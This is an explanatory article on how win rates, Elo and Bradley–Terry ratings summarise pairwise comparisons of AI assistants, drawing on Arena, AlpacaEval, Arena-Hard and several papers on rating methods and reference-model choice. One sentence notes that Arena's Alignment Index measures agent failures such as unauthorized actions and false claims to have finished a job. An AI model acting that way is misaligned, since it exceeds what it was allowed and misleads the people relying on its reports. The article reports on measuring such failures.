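# Win rates, Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry ratings as summaries of how good an assistant is

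## How comparisons between assistants become one number

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that answer users' prompts. To find out which of two assistants is better, researchers and companies often give both the same prompt and ask a judge, either a person or another language model, which answer is better. After hundreds or millions of these comparisons, they combine the results into one number for each assistant.

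Comparisons between assistants are usually summarized as a win rate or a rating. A win rate is the share of comparisons that an assistant wins against a stated opponent. A rating places an assistant on a common scale with many others, as chess ratings do for players, and is usually calculated with the Elo or Bradley–Terry method. Developers quote these numbers when they release a model, and researchers quote them as evidence that a new training method works.

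Evaluators compare answers in pairs because most requests to an assistant, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no answer key that a program could check against. People can score each letter out of ten, but different graders use the scale differently, and a tired grader may mark differently from a fresh one. Most of this difficulty goes away when the same person judges two letters side by side. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". They collected comparisons, and noted that the makers of LaMDA, a dialogue model from Google, had collected absolute ratings instead. A comparison shows which of two answers the grader thought was better, but not whether either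 was good.

### One comparison, from prompt to verdict

On Arena, a public website where anyone can vote between two models, a user might ask for help turning down a colleague's wedding invitation. The site picks two models, sends the request to both and shows the answers side by side without the models' names. One answer might be a short, warm note, and the other might offer several versions under headings. The user then votes for one. LMArena, as the site was called until January 2026, explained to newcomers that they could also call a tie or say that neither answer was good enough.

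Arena reveals the two models' names only after the user votes, and then draws new models for the next answer, according to its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Before voting, the user can send follow-up prompts to the same pair. Hiding the names protects the ranking from voters who may vote for a company rather than an answer. Arena also has a mode in which users choose the two models themselves and see their names, but it excludes those votes from the public leaderboard, according to its *FAQ*. The rating calculation uses only the two model names and the verdict, leaving out the voter's reasons and the strength of the preference.

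A judge model can make the same comparison in place of a person. A researcher starts with a fixed list of prompts and stores each assistant's answers. A script then puts one prompt and two assistants' answers into a template with instructions on what to look for, and sends it to the judge model. The judge model returns a label such as "A is better", sometims with a grade ("slightly", "much"), and the script records it. The founders of Arena helped establish this method, and Arena's *How It Works* lists the 2023 paper that introduced it among the site's own research.

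Judge models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the template, so careful researchers run each comparison twice, with the answers swapped. Many of them record a tie if the verdict changes with the order. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that people also favoured the model on the left in one class of votes, and Arena now corrects for this bias when it calculates ratings. Teams use judge models mostly because they are fast and cheap enough to rerun a whole evaluation after every training run, which would be impractical with paid readers. The evaluation itself cannot show whether the judge model's preferences match those of the people who will use the assistant.

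### From verdicts to a win rate or a rating

Calculating a win rate only requires counting. Suppose three assistants, P, Q and S, each answer 100 prompts, and a judge compares every answer with one from a fourth model, R. R is the reference model (some papers say baseline or anchor) because all three assistants are compared with it.

| Assistant | Wins against R | Ties | Losses | Win rate, a tie counting as half a win |
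|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 10 | 30 | 65% |
| Q | 45 | 20 | 35 | 55% |
| S | 30 | 10 | 60 | 35% |

If each tie counts as half a win, Q's win rate is (45 + 10) / 100, or 55%. Counting only outright wins gives 45% for the same record, and dropping the 20 ties gives 45 out of 80, about 56%. Anyone reporting a win rate therefore needs to name the opponent and say how they treated ties.

The table contains no comparisons between P and Q, but P did better against R than Q did, which suggests that P would beat Q. Ratings make this kind of inference systematic by assuming that each model has one underlying strength, and that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their strengths.

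Elo ratings were first used in chess. Each player has a score, and after each game points pass from the loser to the winner, many if the result was a surprise and few if it was expected. Bradley–Terry ratings are instead the set of scores that best fits all the recorded comparisons taken together. In a technical post on the two approaches, Arena explains that Elo scores never settle because they are updated as results arrive, so they can follow a changing situation but will not converge on a fixed true value even where one exists.

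Both kinds of rating usually appear on the chess scale, where a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change any predictions. Arena calls its conversion to the chess range "purely cosmetic". The names cause some confusion because many people use "Elo" for any score on the chess scale. An older LMArena help page described the site's scores as Elo ratings updated with each vote, while the current Arena page names Bradley–Terry and mentions Elo only as a similar system.

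### One reference model or a pool

The table above follows the simpler of the two common designs, in which every model is compared with the same reference model. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2023, a judge model compares each assistant's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed OpenAI model. Arena-Hard, from the team behind Arena, uses the same design with harder prompts. Its first edition had 500 prompts, which an automated procedure picked from conversations on Arena, and its reference model was an early version of GPT-4. Most papers on training methods use the design on a smaller scale. The researchers train a model, then report how often a judge prefers its answers to those of the model they started from, or of a model trained with a rival method.

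In the other design, which Arena uses, many models are compared with one another and the evaluator calculates ratings for the whole pool. Arena needs ratings because its pool contains so many possible pairings. Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard on 22 November 2026. Comparing the rest with a single reference model would take 426 pairings, while comparing every model with every other would take 90,951. Arena's 9,241,799 votes would come to about a hundred per pairing if they were spread evenly, but they are not. The list still includes models from early 2023 that had left general use years before the newest ones appeared, so the two groups are unlikely to have been compared directly. Ratings connect them through chains of shared opponents.

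Readers can interpret a win rate against a single reference model R, such as 65%, without knowing about any third model, but every score then depends on the choice of R. Using a pool spreads this dependence over many opponents. The resulting rating means nothing outside the pool, however, and is reliable only to the extent that one strength per model explains all the results.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, were using both designs before Arena existed. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published a figure that gave each model an Elo score and showed how often crowdworkers preferred its answers to those of one fixed model. The fixed model had 52 billion parameters, and they had trained it to behave as if it had a set of written instructions in front of it. They also hired professional writers to compose an assistant's side of conversations,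 and crowdworkers preferred the trained model to the writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against reading this as a measure of performance on real tasks.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In September 2024 it got its own website, which LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented as a step towards independence from LMSYS, the research collective that had built it. It became a company called LMArena in 2025 and changed its name to Arena on 28 January 2026. It then claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. Five months later, Arena (2026) claimed more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes in total. The company makes money by selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, including some whose models it ranks.

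Only some of those votes count toward the text leaderboard, because Arena also ranks models that produce images, video and websites. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text list with a rating of 1,527, seven points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google. On the chess scale, a seven-point lead corresponds to an expected 51 wins or so for every 49 losses. A user who tried both models on a few dozen prompts would have almost no chance of noticing the difference.

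The lead is also smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. In its table of 18 November, Arena gave the leader 1,526 points, plus or minus 10, from 4,273 votes, and the runner-up 1,522, plus or minus 5, from 20,779 votes. It said either model's true rank could be anywhere from first to third. More votes narrow the interval. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, about twenty points further down, had 84,375 votes and a margin of only 3. These margins account for chance variation in which votes came in, but not for the possibility that different voters or a different kind of prompt would have produced another order.

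### Choices behind the number

Whoever publishes a win rate or a rating has already made several decisions that the number does not display.

A win rate depends most obviously on the opponent. An assistant that beats a weak reference model 90% of the time may lose to most of its current rivals, and reference models soon become outdated. The version of GPT-4 that the first edition of Arena-Hard used ranked 307th on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. The choice of opponents is less visible in a pool, but someone still decides which models to include and how often each pair is compared.

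How ties are treated affects published ratings. Arena also publishes a version of its text ratings that leaves out ties, and in the copy of 18 November this raised the leader's rating from 1,526 to 1,550. The models just behind it rose by similar amounts, so the order at the top stayed the same. But anyone who compared ratings across the two versions could mistake the difference for an improvement in the model.

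Prompts matter because assistants have different strengths. Arena (2026) showed the same leader one point ahead of the runner-up, instead of seven, on prompts about software and IT, which account for about a third of the votes on the text leaderboard. The mix of prompts on a leaderboard can also change over time. In March 2026 Arena began converting a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and it has counted the resulting votes since 12 May. Arena acknowledged that these comparisons have longer and harder prompts, involve more coding, and never end in a tie. A model's score could therefore have changed that spring even if the model and its rivals had not.

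A win rate also depends on who judges. Arena's voters are site visitors who choose to vote, Anthropic's in 2022 were paid crowdworkers, and a benchmark such as AlpacaEval uses a single judge model, whose biases affect all 805 verdicts in the same direction. There is no reason to expect these judges to agree, or to expect a win rate from one to predict a win rate from another.

Finally, a rating depends on which quality the judge has in mind. Arena asks voters which answer best fits their needs and lets them decide whether that means accuracy, tone or brevity. Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers two tasks. In one, crowdworkers sought help with ordinary work and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, so a model did better when it was chosen less often. The researchers kept the two sets of verdicts separate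 and reported one score for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Arena's text leaderboard has no separate harmlessness score. In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, but it draws on sessions in which models carry out tasks as agents, and it measures failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a job.

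## What a win rate, an Elo rating and a Bradley–Terry rating compute and assume

A win rate only averages the verdicts for one pair of models. Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings add a formula for how often any model should beat any other.

### The win rate as an average over prompts

Calculating a win rate doesn't require any assumption about what makes one model better than another. A model with a win rate of 60% may be slightly better than its opponent at everything, or it may win nearly every comparison about code and lose most about poetry. The win rate is correct in both cases, as long as the prompts are a fair sample of those the evaluator cares about.

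Because a win rate assumes so little, it applies to only one opponent. Suppose P beats the reference model R on 60% of prompts and Q beats R on 70%. These two win rates barely limit how often Q beats P, even if the judge never contradicts itself on any prompt. Say that Q beats R on every prompt where P does, and on another 10%. On that extra 10%, Q's answer is better than R's and R's is better than P's, so Q must beat P. On the remaining 90%, P and Q either both beat R or both lose to it, so either may have the better answer. Q's win rate against P could therefore be anything from 10% to 100%.

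A win rate also has a sampling error, because another set of prompts would have given a slightly different figure. For n prompts and a win rate of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points and the 95% margin is about twice that, ±3.5 percentage points, which is 24 rating points on the chess scale. Counting ties as half a win makes the margin a little smaller. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts, and separating a true 51% from an even match takes about 9,600.

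This margin covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5's win rate on Arena-Hard was 79.0% with one judge model and 49.1% with another, with published margins of 2 and 2.5 percentage points. Both margins may describe the sampling error accurately, but neither accounts for the much larger difference between judges.

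### The Elo update and the order of comparisons

The number of points that change hands in an Elo update depends on an expected score. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A's expected score, E, is 0.5 when the ratings are equal and 10/11, or about 0.91, when A leads by 400 points. After the comparison, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 if A won, 0 if it lost and 0.5 for a tie. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The evaluator chooses the constant K, called the K-factor. In chess it is usually 16 for masters and 32 for novices, according to *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024). With K at 32, a favourite with a 400-point lead gains about 3 points for a win and loses about 29 for a loss.

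An Elo rating depends on the order in which the comparisons are processed. Suppose A and B both start at 1000 with K = 32, and each wins once.

| Step | A's expected score | A's rating | B's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1000 | 1000 |
| A wins | 0.500 | 1016 | 984 |
| B wins | 0.546 | 998.5 | 1001.5 |

B ends ahead because it won when A was the favourite, which earned it more points. If B had won first, A would have finished ahead. Chess federations have good reason to give recent games more weight, since players improve and decline. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so the order of the votes is irrelevant to how good it is.

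A larger K makes ratings adjust faster but also makes them noisier. If two equally good models are compared only with each other and K is 32, the gap between their ratings keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of roughly 76 points, however many comparisons are made. With K at 1, the standard deviation falls to about 13 points, but the ratings move so slowly that 350 comparisons close only about two-thirds of the distance from the starting gap to the correct one.

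Boubdir and colleagues measured both effects. They simulated 1,000 verdicts between two models with a biased coin, reshuffled them up to 10,000 times, and recalculated the ratings for each order from a starting value of 1400. When one model won at least 60% of the comparisons, the order made little difference. When the win rate was close to 50%, ratings from a single order often ranked the weaker model first, especially when K was high. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 orders removed most of this instability.

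Boubdir and colleagues found the same pattern in votes from Arena, after removing ties. Voters preferred Claude 1 to Claude 2.1 by 59% to 41%, and Elo ranked the pair consistently whatever the settings. Votes between two versions of GPT-4 split 51% to 49%, and their ranking from a single ordering of the votes was unreliable. They recommend averaging over 100 or more orderings, with a small K for closely matched models and a larger K where the difference is clear.

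They also concluded that Elo does not reliably preserve transitivity, the property that if A beats B and B beats C, then A ranks above C. But the wrong ranking in one of their simulations probably arose because the ratings had not yet converged. The simulated preferences contained no contradiction. A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and the evaluators never compared A with C. With K at 1, the average over 100 orders put B 20 points above A. With K at 16, it put A 7 points above B, almost exactly the gap that a 51% win rate implies.

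Reshuffling the verdicts also adds no evidence. A thousand verdicts that split near 50% have a sampling margin of about 21 rating points, while a true win rate of 51% corresponds to a gap of only 7. Averaging over more orders gives a steadier estimate from those thousand verdicts, but another thousand might still reverse the ranking.

### The Bradley–Terry fit

The Bradley–Terry method uses the same formula as Elo for the chance that one model beats another, but looks for the ratings under which all the recorded verdicts would have been most probable. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, write this probability, the likelihood, as a product over all pairs of models. Each pair contributes

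p^w × (1 − p)^l

where p is the chance that the formula gives the first model of beating the second, w is how often it did, and l is how often it lost. A computer adjusts the ratings until the product is as large as possible. The dates of the comparisons appear nowhere in it, so the order cannot matter, and two models with one win each receive equal ratings.

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a model's rating is proportional to the sum of S − E over all its comparisons. Where the likelihood is highest, this slope is zero, so each model's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won, with a tie counting as half a win. If a model won 640 of 1,000 comparisons, its rating is the one at which the formula predicts 640 wins against the opponents it met.

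The Elo update uses the same difference, S − E, but applies it to one comparison at a time. Liu and colleagues therefore describe Elo as a crude way of approaching the Bradley–Terry solution, with steps that rarely converge. They also repeat Ernst Zermelo's 1929 result that the likelihood has at most one peak once an evaluator fixes one model's rating. It may have no peak, for instance if a model has won every comparison, because a higher rating for that model would always fit better. Many evaluators add a small penalty for extreme ratings to prevent this.

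In a round robin, where every model meets every other equally often, Bradley–Terry ratings rank the models in the same order as their average win rates. The fitted ratings make each model's expected number of wins, which is the sum of its predicted chances of winning each comparison, equal its observed number. If we add an imaginary comparison of each model with itself, worth exactly half a win, every model faces the same list of opponents and the order doesn't change. A model with a higher rating has a better predicted chance against each opponent on that list, so it has more expected wins and therefore more observed wins. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proves this for random pairings in which every pair is equally likely. The result holds even if the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong.

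The Bradley–Terry ranking therefore differs from a ranking by win rate only when the models have been compared with different opponents. Suppose P won 60% of its comparisons with Q, Q won 90% against T, and S won 70% against T. S has a higher win rate than P only because T is weak. The Bradley–Terry fit places Q 382 points above T, P another 70 above Q, and S 147 above T. This puts P 305 points ahead of S, although the two were never compared directly.

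Liu and colleagues found a milder version of this in early Arena votes. Two small models, Koala 13B and Vicuna 7B, had won equally often against stronger models, and their comparisons with each other did not show which was better. Koala had more wins against weak models, and Elo ranked it higher. The Bradley–Terry fit ranked Vicuna higher because it had lost less often to both stronger and weaker models.

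### Adding the reliability of voters

Liu and colleagues proposed two methods to address unstable Elo ratings. The first, m-ELO, fits all the votes at once and is the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The second, am-ELO, drops the assumption that all voters are equally good at telling models apart. It gives each voter an ability score, which multiplies the rating gap in the formula. A voter with a high score is likely to choose the stronger model even when the gap is small. A voter with a score of zero votes at random, and one with a negative score tends to prefer the models that most people rank lower.

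The researchers tested the methods on Arena votes from April to June 2023, keeping only the 42 voters with at least 50 votes each, which left 4,321 votes on 20 models. The plain Bradley–Terry fit predicted held-out votes about as well as Elo averaged over 1,000 orders, with a mean squared error of 0.1234 against 0.1238. Adding voter abilities, as am-ELO does, lowered the error to 0.1208. am-ELO had a larger advantage when the researchers corrupted some of the voters' verdicts, for example by flipping them. Its rankings then showed only about 30% as much inconsistency with the original ranking as those from the other two methods.

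This protects a ranking against careless or malicious voters, but the ability score measures agreement with the majority. A specialist who keeps rejecting fluent answers because they contain errors might receive a low or negative score, just like someone who clicks the wrong button. The method also needs many votes per person. The full dataset came from 13,000 internet addresses, and very few of those voters had voted often enough to be included in the analysis.

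### With one reference model, a rating is a transformed win rate

Some benchmarks compare every model with one reference model and then publish Bradley–Terry ratings, which can look like more information than a list of win rates. It is the same information on another scale. If a model has met only R, its expected wins can equal its observed wins only if the formula returns exactly its win rate against R. Solving for the rating gap gives

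lead over R = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

where p is the win rate. The fraction is the odds of winning, so the rating is the logarithm of the odds multiplied by 400. Because it rises whenever p rises, the two rankings always coincide.

In the earlier example, P's 60% win rate against R becomes a lead of 70 points, and Q's 70% becomes a lead of 147. The 77-point gap implies that Q beats P 60.9% of the time. But no judge has compared P with Q, and the win rates alone allowed anything from 10% to 100%. The precise figure comes entirely from the assumption that a single strength per model determines every result.

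An error bar does not show this. If each win rate came from 805 prompts and their errors were independent, the gap would be 77 points plus or minus 36, or a win rate for Q of 56% to 66%. Ten times as many prompts would make the interval about a third as wide, but the prediction could be just as wrong. Testing the prediction requires comparing P and Q directly, or at least comparing them with several other opponents.

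### How rating points convert into win rates

A percentage point of win rate corresponds to more rating points near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from a win rate of 50% to 55% adds 35 rating points, while going from 90% to 95% adds 130.

| Win rate | Lead in rating points | 95% margin with 805 prompts, in percentage points | The same margin in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3.5 | 24 |
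| 60% | 70 | 3.4 | 24 |
| 70% | 147 | 3.2 | 26 |
| 80% | 241 | 2.8 | 30 |
| 90% | 382 | 2.1 | 40 |
| 95% | 511 | 1.5 | 55 |

The choice of scale can therefore make the same improvement look small or large. Suppose one training method raises a model's win rate from 50% to 58% and another raises a different model's from 90% to 95%. The first gain is larger in percentage points, but the second is more than twice as large in rating points (130 against 56). Percentage points are the natural measure of how many more users will prefer the model's answer to the reference model's. Rating points are more useful for predicting results against other opponents, if the formula holds.

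Most differences at the top of Arena's text leaderboard are small on either scale. The ratings in Arena's table of 22 November 2026 imply the following results for the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, which is rated 1,527.

| Opponent | Rating | Leader's lead | Implied win rate for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (5th) | 1,507 | 20 | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (10th) | 1,501 | 26 | 53.7% |
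| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1,493 | 34 | 54.9% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,481 | 46 | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 62.8% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78.2% |

On these figures, someone who switched from the fifteenth model to the first would prefer the new model's answer about 55 times in 100. Arena lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash as costing about a hundredth as much as the leader, yet it should still win more than a third of comparisons against the leader.

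Sampling error makes the implied win rates less precise than they look in the table. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reprinted Arena's margins of error from a week earlier, when Claude Opus 5.5 was 19 points behind the leader. The margins were 6 points for Opus and 10 for the leader. If the two errors are independent, the gap was uncertain by 12 points either way, so the leader's win rate against Opus could have been between 51% and 54%.

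### Checking the units

These conversions work only if the ratings are on the chess scale, and papers use several other scales. Boubdir and colleagues and Daynauth and colleagues use powers of ten and divide the gap by 400, as chess does. Tang and colleagues use powers of e (about 2.72) with no divisor, so a lead of 1 means odds of 2.72 to 1 and equals about 174 chess points. Kargi and Salinas fit their ratings on the same scale as Tang and colleagues, then multiply by 400/ln 10 (about 174) to convert to chess points and add 1,500. Liu and colleagues leave a constant in the formula unspecified, and it has to be about 0.0058 to reproduce the chess scale.

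Arena's own description is confusing because its technical post on extensions of the Bradley–Terry model gives the formula with powers of e but reports multiplying the results by 400 and adding 1,000. Taken literally, a 400-point lead would give odds of only 2.72 to 1, a win rate of 73% instead of 91%, and every gap in the table above would imply a smaller advantage than it appears to.

The published margins suggest that Arena uses the chess scale and the post leaves out a step. In the table that IT之家 reprinted, Meta's Muse Wonder had 12,696 votes and a margin of 6 points. For a model that wins about half its comparisons against opponents with well-established ratings, that many votes should give a 95% margin of about 6 points on the chess scale, or about 14 if the post is read literally. For Claude Fable 5, with 45,469 votes, the expected margins are 3 points on the chess scale and 7 on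 the literal reading, and the published margin was 4.

### How well the ratings predict

A single number per model can't be expected to explain every vote, so it matters how large the errors are. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry formula on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis, Go and 1.5 million Arena comparisons among 129 models. They split each set in half at random, fitted ratings to one half, and checked whether those ratings could improve a new Bradley–Terry fit on the other half. If the formula were exactly right, the first half's ratings would not help, because the new fit would already contain everything useful.

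The extra information did help, and the researchers rejected the formula for all eight. The evidence was weakest for Arena, where the standard version of the test found no departure from the formula. The researchers rejected it there only after building the extra information in a different way, which gave a p-value of 0.001. With 1.5 million comparisons, a test can also detect departures too small to matter in practice.

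They next compared how well different systems predicted each result from earlier results. Besides Elo, they tried a version of it with several numbers per player, which can represent cycles, and a method that uses only each pair's past record. They scored each system by its average log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions and equals 0.693 for a system that always predicts 50%.

| Data | Comparisons per player or model | Elo | Several numbers per player | Record of each pair |
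|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Tang and colleagues explain Elo's success by dividing the loss into two parts. The first is the error that would remain even with the best possible ratings, because the formula is wrong. The second, which they call regret, is the extra loss from having to learn the ratings along the way. A more flexible system reduces the first part but has more numbers to learn, so it does badly when each player has few games. Their mathematical guarantee for Elo holds even if the formula is wrong, but only if the steps shrink over time, which they don't when K is constant.

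By this explanation, the flexible systems should have done best on Arena, which has 23,157 comparisons per model, but they gained nothing there. This suggests that the Bradley–Terry formula, though wrong in detail, was close enough for predicting an average Arena vote. The result is weaker evidence about any particular pair, because a large error on a rare pairing hardly changes the average. The losses are also not far below 0.693, so even a good rating leaves most of the outcome of a single vote unexplained, because models are often close in quality and people want different things.

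*Ranking Unraveled*, by Daynauth and colleagues, compares four rating methods on both their rankings and their predictions. Besides Elo and Bradley–Terry, it tests Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and a Markov-chain method, in which imaginary walkers move from losers towards winners. The data are 244,978 Arena comparisons among 57 models and 2,858 comparisons among 11 models from SLAM, a study where each model has nearly the same number of comparisons.

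They counted how often a ranking kept the order of three models when voters had preferred the first to the second and the second to the third. They also predicted the number of wins in a held-out quarter of the data and scored the predictions from 0 to 1.

| Method | Triples in order, Arena | Triples in order, SLAM | Prediction score, Arena | Prediction score, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
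| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On the evenly balanced SLAM data, the methods predicted almost equally well, and the Bradley–Terry ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking by win rate. On the uneven Arena data, the correlation fell to 0.91, as expected from the result about round robins.

Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo despite its high prediction score, because its rankings changed with K and sometimes remained unstable after 1,000 reshuffles. This contradicts the more optimistic advice in *Elo Uncovered*. Daynauth and colleagues recommend Bradley–Terry for small or balanced datasets and Glicko for large, uneven ones, where they think Bradley–Terry overrates models with lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo.

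The case against Bradley–Terry on the Arena data is hard to accept as it stands. The fit makes each model's expected wins equal its observed wins, so it can overrate GPT-4 Turbo against some opponents only by underrating it against others. There is also little room for overfitting, because the fit estimates fewer than 60 ratings from more than 180,000 comparisons. The low score may come from how the researchers counted wins or handled ties. Their finding that Elo is sensitive to K is better supported, since Boubdir and colleagues found it too.

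A method can also rank models correctly but get the gaps between their ratings wrong. Kargi and Salinas had eight judge models decide comparisons among 55 models from Arena, fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the verdicts, and compared them with ratings from human votes. The rankings agreed well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. But the ratings were off by 28 to 63 points on average, because the judge models' verdicts widened the gaps between strong and weak models. A win rate calculated from such a gap estimates how often the judge model would prefer the stronger model's answer, which is more often than people would.

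Their explanation is that a narrow preference and an overwhelming one both count as one win. When they kept the Bradley–Terry formula but replaced each verdict with a probability based on the judge model's scores for the two answers, the average error fell to 17.9 points.

The choice of which models to compare can distort ratings more than any of the problems above. Tang and colleagues show that, when the formula is wrong and the pairings are uneven, a rating can put two models in the wrong order even with unlimited data. For example, suppose A beats B 55% of the time, A and B each beat C 60% of the time and D 90% of the time, and C beats D 55% of the time. A does at least as well as B against every opponent. But if the evaluator compares only A with C, C with D, and B with D, the Bradley–Terry fit puts A 105 points above D and B 382 points above D. B is then rated 277 points above A, even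 though A usually beats it. More votes on the same three pairings would narrow the error bars but not correct the order.

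## The choice of the reference model and of the opponents

When an evaluator compares every model with one reference model R, a prompt helps to rank two models P and Q only if they get different verdicts against R. A very strong reference model beats nearly every other model on most prompts, and a very weak one loses to nearly every other model, so either choice wastes much of the evaluation.

Suppose a judge compares each of 21 models with the reference model R on one prompt, and k of them beat R. The prompt then separates k × (21 − k) of the 210 pairs of models, those in which one model beats R and the other doesn't. If 10 models win, it separates 110 pairs, or 52%. If one wins, it separates 20, and if none win, it separates none. Even a reference model in the middle of the field therefore leaves about half the pairs undecided on each prompt, unless the judge also grades how clear each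 win was.

### An experiment with 22 reference models

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice matters. They used 22 models, including o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second edition, of which 500 are hard requests about subjects such as software, mathematics and logic, and 250 ask for creative writing. Five openly available judge models compared every pair of models on every prompt, making 173,250 comparisons each and 866,250 in all.

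The researchers had results for every pairing of the 22 models, so they could use each model in turn as the reference and rank the models by their win rates against it. They compared each of these rankings with a Bradley–Terry ranking fitted to all pairs and with Arena's ranking from human votes as of September 2025. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

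With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference model was Gemma 3 27B, which ranked near the middle. Using it gave a ranking with a tau of 0.957 against the all-pairs ranking, which means that the two rankings ordered only 5 of 231 pairs differently. The worst reference model was o3, the strongest of the 22, with a tau of 0.818 and 21 pairs ordered differently. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest, did almost as badly at 0.827. Agreement with the all-pairs ranking was high for reference models in the middle of the ranking and low for those at either end.

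| Judge model | Tau with the all-pairs ranking, best reference | The same, o3 as reference | Tau with Arena's ranking, best reference | The same, o3 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

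These figures come from the paper's full lists of all 22 reference models. Its summary table of judges gives different best and worst values (for example, 0.983 and 0.844 for DeepSeek-V3) without explanation. In the full lists, o3 is the worst reference model for all five judges on both measures. The drop is less regular for weak reference models. Llama 4 Maverick was a better reference than average with the two GPT-OSS judges, perhaps because they ranked it higher.

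Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on AlpacaEval's prompts with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The best reference models were Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, which each gave a ranking with one of the 55 pairs in the wrong order. Using Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, as the reference gave a ranking with 11 pairs in the wrong order.

### Informative prompts and the size of a benchmark

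o3 is a poor reference because no other model beat it on about 500 of the 750 prompts. To put a number on this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if their verdicts against the reference differ, and average this over all prompts and all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest figure of the 22. Reference models with more informative prompts also tended to give rankings closer to the all-pairs ranking.

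The 45% overstates how well o3 works as a reference model for win rates. The judges could return five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win, and the researchers counted a slight loss and a clear loss as different, which a win rate does not. There were only about 250 prompts on which any model beat o3. Even if the models split evenly between wins and losses on each of these, wins and losses alone would separate no more than about 17% of pairs. The rest of the 45% must come from ties and from the difference between slight and clear losses.

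The smaller the share of informative prompts, the larger a benchmark has to be. Suppose P gets the better verdict on 55% of the prompts that are informative for P and Q. An evaluator needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. That means 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the reference and 1,372 with o3. Arena-Hard has 750. If P gets the better verdict on 65% of the informative prompts, the totals fall to 110 and 149.

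If one model wins 55% of the informative prompts against another, their win rates with o3 as the reference differ by at most 4.5 percentage points. Gaps of this size are common between competing models, but Arena-Hard is too small to detect them reliably. At the average level of informativeness, a statistical test that also uses the judge's grades reduces the number of prompts needed from 1,143 to 930, but this is still more than Arena-Hard has.

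Adding prompts does not make up for a bad reference model. In random subsets of 50 to 750 prompts, rankings from an average reference model agreed better with Arena as the subsets grew, and at about 600 prompts they agreed about as well as the all-pairs ranking did. Rankings with o3 as the reference still agreed with Arena much less. Comparing P and Q directly avoids the problem, because each prompt then needs one comparison instead of two and helps rank them unless the comparison is a tie.

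### Is the reference as important as the judge?

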